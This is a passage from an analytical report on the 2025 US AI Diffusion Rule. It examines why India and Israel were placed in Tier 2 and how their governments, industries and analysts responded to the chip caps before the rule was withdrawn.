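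If Allen was right, smuggling explains the exclusion of Singapore and Turkey, and the Shreya case makes it a reasonable explanation for India's. It does not obviously explain the exclusion of Switzerland or Poland. Taiwan, which was on the list, also had a serious leak. In October 2024, the month of Bloomberg's report, researchers found that a Huawei AI processor contained a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, despite US controls. BIS could still have distinguished Taiwan from India, because its criterion concerned a government's measures and did not require a spotless record. Taiwan restricted exports to Russia, while Indian law permitted Shreya's sales. Taiwan also makes most of Nvidia's chips, so a cap on the chips it could receive would have been awkward for both the US and Taiwan.

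BIS may have wanted a short list. In its explanation of the rule, it argued that every export of advanced AI technology raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is reliable and the country is an ally with strong controls. The Carnegie Endowment described a further aim of keeping the most capable systems under the physical control of the United States and its closest allies. Both are reasons for a short list, but neither explains why New Zealand was on it and Poland was not. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025), which objected to the treatment of Portugal, Switzerland and Poland, dismissed the selection as "driven exclusively by optics, not facts".

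Of the omissions discussed here, India's has the best-supported explanation. Indian law allowed a large, documented trade in restricted servers, which is relevant to BIS's first criterion. Israel's unfinished agreement with Washington may be a similar reason for its omission, but the evidence is thinner. Nobody seems to have offered a convincing explanation for Poland or Switzerland, which suggests that the published criteria were not the only basis for the list.

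### Arguments for and against the placement

The argument for capping India and Israel rests largely on what they could gain by tightening their controls. Allen called the rule a "diplomatic carrot". A government that agreed to separate its AI sector from China's could double its country's cap. Allen saw Microsoft's deal with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, as a model. That deal followed long negotiations over what would make Washington comfortable with the exports, and the Diffusion Rule would offer similar terms to everyone. BIS wrote that the caps would also push data-centre operators to meet the conditions for approved status. Another argument for starting with low caps is that Washington can raise them later but cannot recall chips that have already reached China or Russia.

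Companies could also benefit without waiting for their country to change tiers. Allen said that Israel had problems with smugglers but also some trustworthy firms, which could get certified and then buy large numbers of chips. Shah similarly said that government action to stop leaks from India to Russia, China and Iran would help more Indian firms obtain national VEU status. Jones thought the offer meant that countries had to choose between the American and Chinese AI ecosystems and could no longer use one as leverage against the other. That was a demanding condition for India, which has long avoided choosing sides.

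Cooperation could have doubled India's cap, but India would have stayed in Tier 2. In a 2025 CSIS report, Harithas compared this to an upgrade to business class with first class still off limits. The United Arab Emirates, whose deal was supposed to be the model, began with the same cap as India.

Critics thought this was a poor way to treat partners. The Secretariat reported that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, listed India and Israel among the "American friends" in Tier 2 where American companies already had significant data-centre operations. Smith argued that such countries would turn to China if they could not rely on American supplies. Microsoft had a commercial interest in saying so, although Allen had counted the company as neutral or mildly supportive in January. Brookings expected capped countries to develop supply chains outside American jurisdiction and considered India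 and Israel well able to invest in them. Such supply chains were a more distant prospect than this suggests, because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology at some stage of production.

The US could also have kept the tiers without this particular list. A May article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the Trump administration to keep some version of the tiers, crack down harder on smuggling to China and treat major partners such as India, Israel and Poland better. This would have addressed the complaint about the treatment of partners while keeping the leverage that Allen described.

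BIS weakened that leverage by publishing no reasons for individual countries. Israel could guess that Washington wanted the trusted-technology agreement, and India could guess that it wanted an end to shipments like Shreya's, but neither had a public standard to meet. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), shows that BIS's list of countries that had given sufficient assurances was still empty in July 2025. By then the Trump administration had announced the rule's withdrawal, so Rossow's expectation that India would be early in line was never tested.

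## India's response, January to May 2025

When the Diffusion Rule came out, the Indian government was weeks away from naming suppliers for the IndiaAI Mission, its main AI programme. It was aiming for 10,000 GPUs, a fifth of what the country cap allowed, and officials did not treat the cap as an emergency. They assessed the rule, discussed it among themselves and looked to the incoming Trump administration to change it. Industry leaders spoke more openly, though even the semiconductor association expected little harm in the short term. They worried more about the much larger data centres Indian companies hoped to build later, and about returning to a system in which India needed American permission to buy technology.

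### Public and private plans for GPUs

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India’s AI Mission?* puts the share for computing infrastructure at around 40%. The government planned to subsidise GPU rentals rather than buy the GPUs itself. In August 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) asked cloud companies to offer GPUs at an hourly price, and it put the successful bidders on an approved list. Start-ups, researchers and small companies could rent from them at the subsidised rates.

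IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced on 31 January 2025 that more than 18,000 GPUs would be available this way, according to Digital India's *UnionMinister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). A week later he gave the upper house of parliament the details in MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). Qualified bidders had offered 18,693 GPUs at an average of ₹115.85 an hour (about $1.30), 42% below the market price. They had already installed 14,461 of these in their data centres.

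Chips that companies already owned did not count against India's cap, and only 4,232 still had to be imported. Even if all of these had been H100s and had needed licences, they would have used about 8% of the cap. The suppliers could also have imported many of them before the 15 May compliance date, or later under the small-order exception.

The Indian government had few GPUs of its own. MeitY listed 320 A100s (the model before the H100) in a shared system called AIRAWAT, 336 more GPUs in a supercomputer called PARAM Siddhi, and 1,132 that the National Supercomputing Mission was still commissioning. The total was under 1,800, about as many chips as one company could have imported in a year without a licence.

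Three days after the announcement, the Financial Express noted that the cap exceeded the mission's needs. Mathew (2025), in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India*, summarises the newspaper's reasoning: a limit of 50,000 chips until 2027 would not affect a country looking to start with 10,000.

Private companies planned larger projects. Outlook Business describes a plan by Reliance Industries, the conglomerate that owns the Jio telephone network, to build a one-gigawatt AI data centre with Nvidia at Jamnagar in Gujarat. The Tata Group also planned large AI infrastructure with Nvidia, and the data-centre companies Yotta and E2E Networks were expanding into AI cloud services. An H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so one gigawatt would run more than 600,000 of them. No Indian company could have imported that many by 2027, even with national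 VEU status.

| Quantity | GPUs |
|---|---|
| State-owned systems, including those still being commissioned | About 1,800 |
| IndiaAI Mission's original target | 10,000 |
| Offered to the mission by January 2025 | 18,693 |
| Part of that offer not yet installed | 4,232 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 50,000 H100s |
| Ceiling for one Indian company with national VEU status, 2027 | 320,000 H100s |
| Capacity of a one-gigawatt data centre | More than 600,000 H100s |

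Whether the rule threatened "India's AI plans" depends on the project. The government's public programme fitted easily under the cap, but Reliance's much larger Jamnagar project would have exceeded every limit open to an Indian company once finished. Companies normally fill such sites in stages, and the early stages would have needed far fewer chips.

### What the government did

A week before the announcement, relations between the two countries had looked excellent. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, visited New Delhi on 6 January to meet Prime Minister Narendra Modi, foreign minister S. Jaishankar and Ajit Doval, Sullivan's Indian counterpart. The White House celebrated the cooperation that Sullivan and Doval had led through iCET, the initiative on critical and emerging technology, in *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership*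 (2025).

New Delhi's first reaction came on 16 January, when unnamed official sources told the news agency PTI that the commerce and IT ministries were among those examining the rule. "We are evaluating the impact," they said, according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export Sources* (2025). PTI called the rule a proposal, although it had legally taken effect three days earlier. The mistake is understandable, since exporters did not yet have to comply and a new president was about to take office.

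Outlook Business, drawing on the Economic Times, reports that MeitY shared its analysis and concerns with Doval's office. An unnamed official said that India would raise the matter through iCET, since Doval led that channel, and described the situation as "not an immediate crisis". The route was sensible because BIS had made a larger country cap depend on an agreement between governments, and the two national security advisers already had a forum to discuss one. But Sullivan was about to leave office, so India would first have to find out who its new counterparts were and whether they cared about iCET.

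On 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, Agarwal (2025) reported in *Modi Government Will Discuss AI Chip Export Curbs with Trump Soon* that India would take its concerns to the new administration. Indian officials thought they could manage within the limits for a year or two but were less confident about the period after 2027. The government was also talking to industry and to the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a state research body, about making an Indian GPU. Four days later, Das (2025) described a similar approach in *Trump, Biden moves steer India's AI policy*, with diplomacy for the immediate risk and locally developed technology for the longer term.

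Ministers said much less about the rule in parliament than unnamed officials told the press. On 7 February, Vaishnaw gave a written reply to a question asking for the delivery schedule of the mission's 10,000 GPUs, but did not mention the American limits. On 13 February, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, answered a question about competition with the United States and China in AI. His reply, the Ministry of External Affairs' *India’s Position Amongst Global Technological Competitors* (2025), praises iCET and lists "addressing regulatory restrictions" among the aims of such partnerships, but does not name the chip rule.

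Modi met Trump at the White House the same day. PMINDIA (2025), the prime minister's website, carries the joint statement from the visit. The two leaders launched an initiative called TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology. Rediff (2025) describes it as a way to bring together governments, universities and private companies. The leaders also promised to work with industry on a "Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure". Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, list the goals for AI that the two sides set:

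- speed up the building of American-made AI infrastructure in India through market access, industry partnerships and investment;
- remove obstacles to financing, powering and connecting it;
- support the development of new AI models and applications.

These goals gave India a better argument than it had in January, though none of them was a promise to raise its cap. Indian negotiators no longer had to ask for an exemption as a favour. They could point out that Washington had committed itself to selling more AI hardware to India while its own regulations limited those sales. The emphasis on American-made infrastructure also suited the new administration, which wanted exports.

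Abhishek Singh, who headed the IndiaAI Mission and was a senior civil servant at MeitY, confirmed in an interview with the Financial Express that the two governments were discussing the cap. The headline of Grover's article, *In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*, appears to quote him. The interview probably dates from January or February 2025, because Singh described the mission's datasets platform, which opened in March, as still to come.

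India seems to have made little progress by April. After Vice President JD Vance visited that month, unnamed insiders said India was considering new negotiations to ease the limit, according to The Mainstream's *India is exploring talks with the US to ease the Biden-era cap* (2025). India would have had less reason to consider new negotiations if the talks that Singh mentioned had been going well. The mission's needs had also grown by then. MeitY expected a second round of bids to add about 15,000 GPUs, for a total above 33,000.

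No formal Indian protest against the rule has become public. Asaduddin Owaisi, an opposition member of the lower house, later asked the government whether it had approached the United States to have India reclassified or exempted. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) replied on 23 July 2025 in a Hindi document, *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता हार्डवेयर निर्यात पर अमेरिकी निबंधनों का प्रभाव* ("Effect of American restrictions on AI hardware exports"). The ministry noted that the US Commerce Department had issued the rule in January and rescinded it on 13 May, and described the IndiaAI Mission at length, but did not say whether India had approached Washington.

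The reply is modest evidence that India never protested formally, since a government that had protested and then seen the rule withdrawn would have had good reason to claim some credit. It is not conclusive, because India was negotiating a trade agreement with Washington in 2025 and may have preferred not to publicise a dispute. The evidence up to May is consistent with officials raising the cap privately with their American counterparts and avoiding public criticism of the rule.

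### Industry's case about large data centres

Ashok Chandak, the president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association (IESA), made the most detailed case against the rule. Chandak conceded that it might not affect India significantly in the short term. But companies might have to delay or scale down data centres that needed several hundred thousand GPUs, Chandak told CIO Insider (*India's AI hardware plans Could be Challenged by Planned Ban*, 2025), and global companies would gain an advantage over Indian ones. Small installations would still allow experiments and some model development.

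Chandak was right about the delay for projects of that size, because they far exceeded the country cap and an Indian company with national VEU status would have had to wait until 2027 for its full allowance. But hardly anyone in India was ready to build on that scale in early 2025. The obvious candidate, Jamnagar, was still at the planning stage.

Chandak also thought India had a good chance of getting approvals. In Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI Export Controls* (2025), he argued that India did not re-export computing chips or manufacture advanced ones, and that the American GPU designers Nvidia and AMD both had large design centres there. His claim about re-exports was weak because it came less than three months after the report of Shreya's server shipments to Russia.

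Chandak sounded more alarmed in other remarks. In a passage about the limits for approved operators, India Seatrade News quotes Chandak's warning that the ceiling "would soon become a deterrent". Chandak gave the limits as 100,000 GPUs for 2025, 270,000 for 2026 and 320,000 for 2027, and seems to have understood them as totals for India. They applied to each approved company separately, so a shortage caused by this ceiling was much further away than Chandak suggested.

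Misreadings of this kind were common in the Indian debate. Some exaggerated the restrictions and others understated them. CIO Insider described 1,700 GPUs a year as the limit for each company, when it was only the amount a company could buy without a licence. Outlook Business and The Mainstream both took the cap of 50,000 to be annual, which implied a total of 150,000, three times the actual figure. Hsiao, in *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties*, gave the allowance for India and other Tier 2 countries as up to 320,000 advanced GPUs.

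### The Carnegie India meeting

On 10 April 2025 the think tank Carnegie India brought together Indian and American officials, companies, lawyers and researchers to discuss the promised AI roadmap. The meeting was part of the annual technology summit that Carnegie India hosts with India's foreign ministry. It was a "Track 1.5" discussion, meaning that officials took part alongside outsiders and nobody's remarks committed a government. Chaudhuri and Mohanty, who wrote up the discussion, reported a predominant view in India that the rule would hamper American companies' plans to build AI infrastructure and develop models there. Both were goals that Modi and Trump had just endorsed.

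An executive at an American semiconductor company predicted that India would soon exceed the cap of 50,000 chips, partly because demand was growing for newer, faster chips. These chips are used to run AI models for large numbers of customers and to power "agents", programs that carry out tasks on their own. The executive put the cap for these chips at roughly 17,000.

The mission's own purchases suggest how quickly India could have used up the comfortable margin it had in January. By late April the mission was waiting for 4,232 GPUs from the first round and expected about 15,000 from the second, or some 19,200 in total. These would have taken up 38% of the cap if they had all been H100s, and would have exceeded it if they had all been of the generation the executive had in mind. This makes the prediction plausible, although it is a worst case because some second-round GPUs were probably older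 models or already in India, and small orders did not count towards the cap.

The executive's second reason was the 7% limit on what an approved American cloud company could place in one Tier 2 country. This limit was separate from the 50,000 cap, which did not cover those companies' chips, but it could still have restricted investment in India, particularly by companies that already had many data centres there. The executive's company presumably wanted to sell more chips, so the forecast deserves some caution.

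The participants did not ask Washington to abolish the rule, but Chaudhuri and Mohanty report general agreement that it needed revising in light of TRUST. They describe its purpose of preventing chip trafficking as sound. They recommended that the Trump administration base the caps on a country's population, use of AI and "friendliness" to the United States. They also recommended simpler paperwork, arguing that most of the relevant companies already had safeguards against trafficking. Basing caps on population would have helped India greatly but not Israel, whose cap would have shrunk under a strict formula.

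Besides chips, participants complained about unreliable power distribution, slow approvals, taxes and the difficulty of financing expensive GPUs. These problems would have slowed the largest Indian data centres with or without an American cap, which makes it harder to say how much of any delay the rule itself would have caused.

### Arguments that India had enough chips

The economist Ajay Shah accepted that the rule imposed new restrictions but denied that they mattered much to the Indian economy. He argued from India's services exports, which totalled $341 billion in 2023–24. Exports of IT services had been growing at about 9% a year after inflation. Much of this work is done by Indian staff for companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. When an American bank adopts AI, it installs or rents the chips at home and its engineers in India connect to them remotely, so a cap on chips entering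 India does not interfere with their work.

Shah also compared AI with software. India built a software export industry worth $163 billion a year with almost no part in developing processors, operating systems or databases, which Western companies supplied under American export controls. Shah argued that India could profit from AI in the same way, and that the idea of India as a contender for leadership in the field was more about pride than about making the country prosperous.

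For AI used within India, Shah pointed to three sources of computing power that the rule left open. Indian companies could rent capacity abroad. They could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, worth about $42 million at Shah's price of $25,000 each. They could also buy unlimited numbers of weaker chips, such as the H20, to run models that others had trained.

This argument is a strong reply to the concern that the rule would leave ordinary Indian businesses short of computing power. It is weaker for ministries and hospitals that must keep their data in India, although American cloud companies with data centres there could have served many of them. It also barely addresses the companies Chandak was worried about. Shah acknowledged that the restrictions fell on large data centres used for training models, but discounted this because India was "largely absent" from that business.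 Reliance and Tata were planning large sites partly to give India a presence in it.

Like Chandak, Shah mistakenly applied the ceiling for one approved company to Tata Communications, Larsen & Toubro, Yotta, Jio and other Indian operators combined, which weakened the case.

Sahu and Rao (2025) got this right in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, written for the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru. They compared the ceiling with real clusters. The 320,000 H100s allowed to one company in 2027 were about three times the number in xAI's Colossus, which they called the world's largest cluster. The IndiaAI Mission was hoping for 10,000 to 18,000.

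The comparison shows convincingly that the rule would not have caused a shortage in 2025. It is a weaker guide to 2027, because it compares a future ceiling with India's present stock, and the mission's expected total had nearly doubled by the end of April. Also, only companies that BIS approved could obtain chips up to that ceiling. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that BIS would approve any Indian company without assurances from the Indian government. They expected smaller operators to struggle to meet the American security standard, and companies with Chinese suppliers to struggle to drop them as required. They also doubted that Indian regulators could track computing power across different types of chip.

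They advised seeking approvals for strategic projects first and negotiating the necessary assurances through iCET and the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia). They also warned that operators who built their data centres to American specifications would find it expensive to switch later to hardware from a company such as Huawei.

After the US withdrew the rule, the Takshashila Institution maintained in *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* that Indian companies had had ways to get all the chips they needed. It still welcomed the repeal, because India gained strategic autonomy, the freedom to make its own choices without depending on a larger power, and because the rule would have discouraged future flows of capital and talent. An investor choosing a data centre site in 2025 has to consider the chips it will need in 2028, and BIS had said nothing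 about those.

### The complaint about India's standing

Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the Indian computer company HCL, objected to the restrictions in principle. He told Digital Terminal that they brought back "the old licensing regime to haunt us again" and compared them to earlier controls on space and nuclear technology. After India's nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998, the United States and other suppliers restricted sales to its nuclear and space programmes, and Indian engineers developed substitutes. Chowdhry feared that the United States might next restrict the machines India needed for its planned chip factories.

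The comparison overstates how severe the 2025 rule was. BIS would have presumed approval for Indian orders up to the cap, and most buyers would not have needed a licence. The fear about machines was better founded. In September 2024 Washington had introduced controls on exports related to chipmaking and quantum computing, but largely exempted the G7 countries and other trusted partners such as Australia. Chowdhry could reasonably see the chip rule as a second case of the United States favouring a group of partners that did not include India.

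Chowdhry wanted India to design its own GPUs using RISC-V, a free and open set of basic instructions for processors, and hoped it could have its own Nvidia within ten years. He wanted the government to raise its design subsidy from ₹30 crore to between ₹50 crore and ₹150 crore, and to open it to all Indian companies. Even the higher figure is only about $17 million, a small fraction of what a leading GPU costs to develop. India also had no high-end chip factories and would need years to build them, according to Business Standard's *GPU Restrictions* (2025). If a Taiwanese factory had used American equipment to make an Indian chip as powerful as the H100, the chip would probably have come under the same US controls. RISC-V might have helped India towards independence in the longer term, but it could not have got a company around the cap by 2027.

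Business Standard instead expressed hope that strong ties with Washington would help India win favoured status. Agarwal reported that Neil Shah, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thought India would first have to prove itself as an American ally. That condition is awkward for India, which does not want a formal alliance.

On 27 April PTI reported, citing sources, that India was likely to use talks on a trade agreement to request the same access to technology as Australia, Britain and Japan, all in Tier 1. The request would cover AI, semiconductors, telecoms equipment, biotechnology and quantum computing, according to Daily Excelsior's *India may seek parity with US on tech access*. The commerce ministry, which was leading the negotiations, declined to comment.

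Ajay Srivastava, founder of the Indian trade think tank GTRI, doubted that Washington would agree. American officials could cite India's export controls, its cybersecurity standards and its military relationship with Russia. Srivastava expected them to offer trusted-partner programmes or licences for particular projects instead. The Diffusion Rule already offered something similar, national VEU status, so bargaining for parity might have got India only a version of what it had been given in January.

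Foreign minister Jaishankar predicted "a very strong national security filter" on semiconductors and AI and said that more powerful countries would be able to shape relationships to their advantage (Pahwa, *When it comes to tech, we are going to see a very*, 1 April 2025). He was speaking generally and did not mention the rule.

The demand for equal treatment was the hardest Indian objection to satisfy within the rule, and it did not depend on how many chips India had. Doubling the cap would have given the IndiaAI Mission a larger allowance than it could use for some time and let companies delay applying for VEU status, but Indian buyers would still have needed permission for large orders that buyers in Australia or Japan could place without it.

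## Israel's response, January to May 2025

Israel also objected to its Tier 2 placement, and raised the matter at a higher political level than India did. Less than four weeks after the announcement, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Donald Trump's nominee for commerce secretary to exempt Israel from the restrictions. Engineers in Israel had helped develop some of the hardware that the United States was now rationing, a grievance few other countries could raise. Opinion within Israel was divided. The business press warned that the rule could wipe out the country's AI industry, while the head of the national AI programme expected Israel to stay well below its cap.

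### Nvidia's Israeli operations and the complaint about design

Nvidia agreed in 2019 to buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment with about 2,000 employees, for about $7 billion. By January 2025 Nvidia employed more than 4,500 people in Israel, according to Globes' *Nvidia deepens commitment to Israel*, compared with 10,000 in India. In the previous year it had spent over $1 billion on two Israeli start-ups, Run:ai and Deci AI.

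Much of Nvidia's work in Israel is still on networking. A cluster of GPUs can train a large model only if the chips exchange data quickly, and Nvidia's Israeli teams developed the Spectrum and Quantum systems that connect them. Other teams there work on processor design and AI software. Intel's Gaudi chips are a clearer example of AI processors designed in Israel, where Intel bought the chip company Habana Labs. TrendForce's *U.S. Three-Tier AI Export Rules May Hit Israel's AI Development* (2025) repeats a warning from Tom's Hardware that Israelis might need American licences even for Gaudi chips.

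Two days after BIS announced the rule, Globes' *Nvidia to invest over $500m in new Israeli computing facility* reported that Nvidia was building one of Israel's largest server farms at Mevo Carmel, near its local headquarters in Yokne'am. The site would draw up to 30 megawatts and hold several thousand of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Nvidia's existing Israeli supercomputer, Israel-1, had just over 2,000 H100s and ranked 34th in the world in November 2024. Wullman's *Nvidia unveils its new technological vision with new R&D center in Israel* notes that the farm would serve only Nvidia's own engineers.

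On 13 January, Globes complained that the United States was restricting exports to Israel of processors partly developed there. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant who advises governments, made the same complaint to a parliamentary committee two days later, asking how Israelis could be good enough to develop the chips but not good enough to buy them.

Helping to design chips gave Israel no legal right to import them. Nvidia and Intel own the designs, and US controls apply to chips containing American technology wherever their engineers live. India, which had more than twice as many Nvidia employees as Israel, could have made the same claim. BIS was also worried about what buyers would do with finished chips, and the skill of Israeli engineers is poor evidence about that.

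The complaint is stronger as an argument about trust. Nvidia lets its Israeli staff work on unreleased technology, which could be worth more to a Chinese competitor than a shipment of H100s. If Washington accepts that risk, a cap on chips for Israeli hospitals and start-ups looks inconsistent. But Nvidia supervises its own staff and laboratories, and has much less control over what customers do with chips after delivery.

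The Mevo Carmel site was far too big for the small-order exception. Three thousand Blackwell chips at about 36,000 TPP each come to 108 million TPP, four times the yearly allowance and 14% of Israel's country cap. The exception for chip development may have covered part of the work there. Chips for designing new processors would have qualified, but chips for work on networking equipment or AI software were less certain to qualify.

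Globes doubted that Nvidia would have chosen to build in Israel if the rule had come earlier, but it had previously predicted in *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* that Nvidia Israel would probably get an exemption quickly. The restrictions would have been harder on Israeli companies that used chips without designing them. Globes named AI21 Labs, which builds language models, and an engineering firm that wanted to build an AI server farm. Neither kind of business could have relied on the development exception.

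### The first warnings

The most pessimistic forecasts appeared on the day of the announcement. In Calcalist's *Israel faces AI crisis under new US export regulations*, unnamed sources in the Israeli market said that every AI processor bound for Israel would need separate approval from an American regulator, which would delay research, data centres and cloud services. The newspaper said the requirement would also apply to graphics cards for gamers and concluded that the rule could effectively wipe out AI activity in Israel.

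Both claims about approval were wrong, because BIS had exempted small orders and most gaming cards. The reporters had only hours to understand a long, complicated document, and Israeli officials were still reading it two days later. Calcalist made a sounder point about renting computing power. Israeli companies could rent it in favoured countries, but they would be competing for it with customers from about 150 other capped countries, some of them much richer.

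The academic computing community reacted more practically. That afternoon Hank Nussbacher sent a message titled *Biden limits chips to Israel* (Nussbacher, 2025) to a high-performance computing mailing list run by IUCC, the computing centre that Israeli universities share. He passed on press reports of a cap of about 50,000 H100s and advised colleagues, with a smiley, to hurry along any orders already on the way. Few universities would have needed the advice, since the small-order exception would have covered them, but following it would have taken little effort and spared them the new paperwork.

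By 14 January, Yair Geva, head of the technology practice at the Israeli law firm Herzog Fox & Neeman, had told Globes that most orders from universities, research institutes, technology companies and health organisations fell below the limit for the rule's small-order exception.

### The Knesset meeting of 15 January

A parliamentary subcommittee on AI met the next morning. Members had proposed the subject, Israel's decline in AI relative to other countries, well before BIS announced the chip rule, though the press described the meeting as an emergency session on the rule. The official transcript, the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 9 מישיבת ועדת משנה של ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025) ("Protocol No. 9 of a meeting of a subcommittee of the Science and Technology Committee"), shows less alarm among officials than appeared in the newspapers.

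Orit Farkash-Hacohen, a former innovation minister, chaired the meeting and was the most alarmed participant. She stressed that the United States had divided countries into close allies and everyone else, and had put Israel in the same group as Yemen. She also told members that the US administration believed Israel lacked a clear national security strategy for technology, though BIS had published no such judgement about Israel or any other country subject to the chip caps.

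Ziv Katzir, who ran Israel's national AI programme, disagreed about the practical danger. On the morning of the announcement, his team feared that Israeli high-tech would come to a sudden halt, but after studying the rule they concluded that it would not. Katzir estimated that the cap was eight to ten times the number of new-generation chips that Israel used in a year. He was troubled instead by the group of countries in which the rule placed Israel.

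Katzir made the common mistake of treating the cap as annual. His figures imply that Israel used between 5,000 and 6,250 such chips a year, so at a constant rate it would have used 15,000 to 18,750 by the end of 2027. That is 30% to 38% of the real cap, even if every chip had counted against it. His conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin. The estimate was also rough because, as Eliabayev pointed out, nobody knew how many GPUs were in Israel, since nobody had ever needed to count them.

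The most ambitious plan before the committee would also have fit under the cap. Ariel Sobelman of the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, wanted the state to build a computer of about 1,290 petaflops for about 4 billion shekels (about $1.1 billion). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and the fastest computer in the world then reached 1,742 petaflops. The committee converted the target to 304.6 million TPP, which equals about 19,300 H100s, or 39% of the cap. Israel could have built the computer and kept buying chips at Katzir's rate without reaching the cap of 50,000 H100s.

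Katzir was too relaxed about the existing project, a national supercomputer that was already late. He expected it to have around 2,000 processors, probably of the Blackwell generation, and assured members that no restriction applied because it was so far below the limit. The project would have used only about 9% of the country cap, but 2,000 B200s amount to 72 million TPP, well above the small-order limit. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026) lists 1,000 B200s for the smaller version, and even those would have exceeded the small-order limit if one buyer had imported them all in the same year.

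The committee called on the government to use the 120 days before compliance was required to win a better placement, and to reach the top tier by the end of 2026. It adopted Sobelman's computing target and asked for a fallback plan in case the rule took effect unchanged.

### The Defense Ministry and the disclosure of military uses

The Defense Ministry was the only part of the government to change its plans at once. Elad Dvir, the head of its AI branch (a colonel according to Globes, a lieutenant colonel elsewhere), told the committee that the ministry would bring forward chip purchases planned for 2026 and 2027. It could legally do so until 15 May. This was expensive insurance, because chips bought in early 2025 would be outdated by the time the army had planned to use them. Dvir did not say how many chips the ministry would buy.

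Sources differ on Dvir's most quoted remark. Globes reported him as saying that Israel was "moving away from defense independence", while in Calcalist's *Israel moves swiftly to acquire AI chips* he speaks of gradually losing security independence. According to the transcript, Farkash-Hacohen suggested that the order was taking Israel further from military technological independence, and Dvir agreed. He added that the Americans already had less formal restrictions on defence cooperation in space and quantum technology, and that restrictions on AI had been only a matter of time.

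Dvir found the numbers "less worrying", because neither the ministry nor the country came near 50,000 chips. He worried more about having to explain to Washington everything the military did with the chips. He expected most of the restrictions to fall on the defence industry, because military uses concerned the Americans most. He did not know how the rule would affect commercial cloud data centres in Israel that the ministry also used.

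Israel's strongest fear was that licence applications would expose military information. An application normally identifies the user and the purpose, and an army that describes its computing needs in detail reveals something about its intelligence and targeting systems. Israel accepts American conditions on weapons such as the F-35, but a fighter aircraft's use is fairly obvious, while the same GPU can sort medical scans or intercepted phone calls.

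The small-order exception would have eased the problem. It required a certificate that disclosed much less than an account of each project. If the ministry's needs were as modest as Dvir suggested, it might rarely have needed a licence. But if BIS had treated the Israeli state as a single buyer, the army might have had to share one allowance with civilian ministries.

Dvir hoped for a defence exemption, or at least Tier 1 treatment for defence. He thought Israel had earned some goodwill by joining an American-backed declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Farkash-Hacohen observed that the declaration had not kept Israel out of Tier 2.

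Defence companies were more anxious about supply. Calcalist's *Israel's defense AI ambitions caught in the crossfire of U.S. chip policy* quotes an unnamed senior executive who feared delays to weapons systems urgently needed in the field, when manufacturers already had record orders. Sobelman warned in the same article that attempts to kill terrorists might fail because commands would be carried out too slowly. That warning seems far-fetched for the period up to 2027, because chips already in Israel would have kept working and the armed forces were stocking up on more. The Defense Ministry's needs could have grown considerably later, as it had just opened an administration for AI and autonomy with a planned budget of several billion shekels.

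### Quiet diplomacy and Netanyahu's request

Other officials at the Knesset described work that had barely begun. Iris Ambor of the Foreign Ministry said Israel was talking to the Americans and that a team from several ministries, led by the National Security Council, was handling the matter. Yosef Gedaliahu of the Innovation Ministry said officials were, at his minister's request, comparing the limits with Israel's actual consumption. Talks had started in Washington, with the aim of moving Israel into the exempt tier.

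The Economy Ministry came closest to admitting a shortcoming on Israel's part, telling Globes on 14 January that it was developing "legislative tools that will meet current US standards". Neither the economy minister nor the Israeli embassy in Washington seems to have taken a public position on the rule. Globes reports that the European Union, by contrast, protested on behalf of its capped members.

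The existing talks on protecting technology were the obvious channel. Farkash-Hacohen, who had helped start them as a minister, believed the current government had let them fade. Yoav Zaks of the National Security Council replied that the working group still existed and had been active until around the US election. Israel was now trying to hand it over intact to the new administration.

Netanyahu himself asked Howard Lutnick for a chip export waiver on 7 February, during a visit to Washington, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025). The Senate had not yet confirmed Lutnick as commerce secretary, so he could not have granted one that day. He discussed the matter but made no promises. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on a report by the Israeli news site Walla, adds that Lutnick agreed to look into it.

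Three days later Netanyahu said of taking Israel off the restricted list, "They plan doing it." But a senior member of the US administration told Axios that it could not start making exceptions, because national security was at stake. Globes expected Washington to ask for safeguards against leaks to China in return, and thought it might save the concession for a wider Middle East agreement. Globes also reported that the subject had not come up in Netanyahu's meeting with Trump.

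Both accounts can be true if Lutnick was sympathetic in private and his colleagues did not want other governments asking for the same thing. Netanyahu also had a political interest in returning with good news. Either way, Israel had no public commitment from Washington in February. The Israeli official who spoke to Axios was still hoping that Trump would change the framework or upgrade Israel.

The administration eventually dropped the restrictions for every country. Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich praised the change and said it would help Israel remain a key economic partner, Israel National News reported. There is little sign that Israel brought about the change. Yudilevich, writing on the Times of Israel's blog pages in May, thought that American companies had probably applied pressure, but considered Trump's coming trip to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were also in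 Tier 2, a likelier reason for the timing.

### Delays, data centres and departing founders

Apart from the military's concern about disclosure, Israelis feared that licensing would delay large buyers, that American cloud companies would build elsewhere and that founders would leave. Each of these problems would have affected different people.

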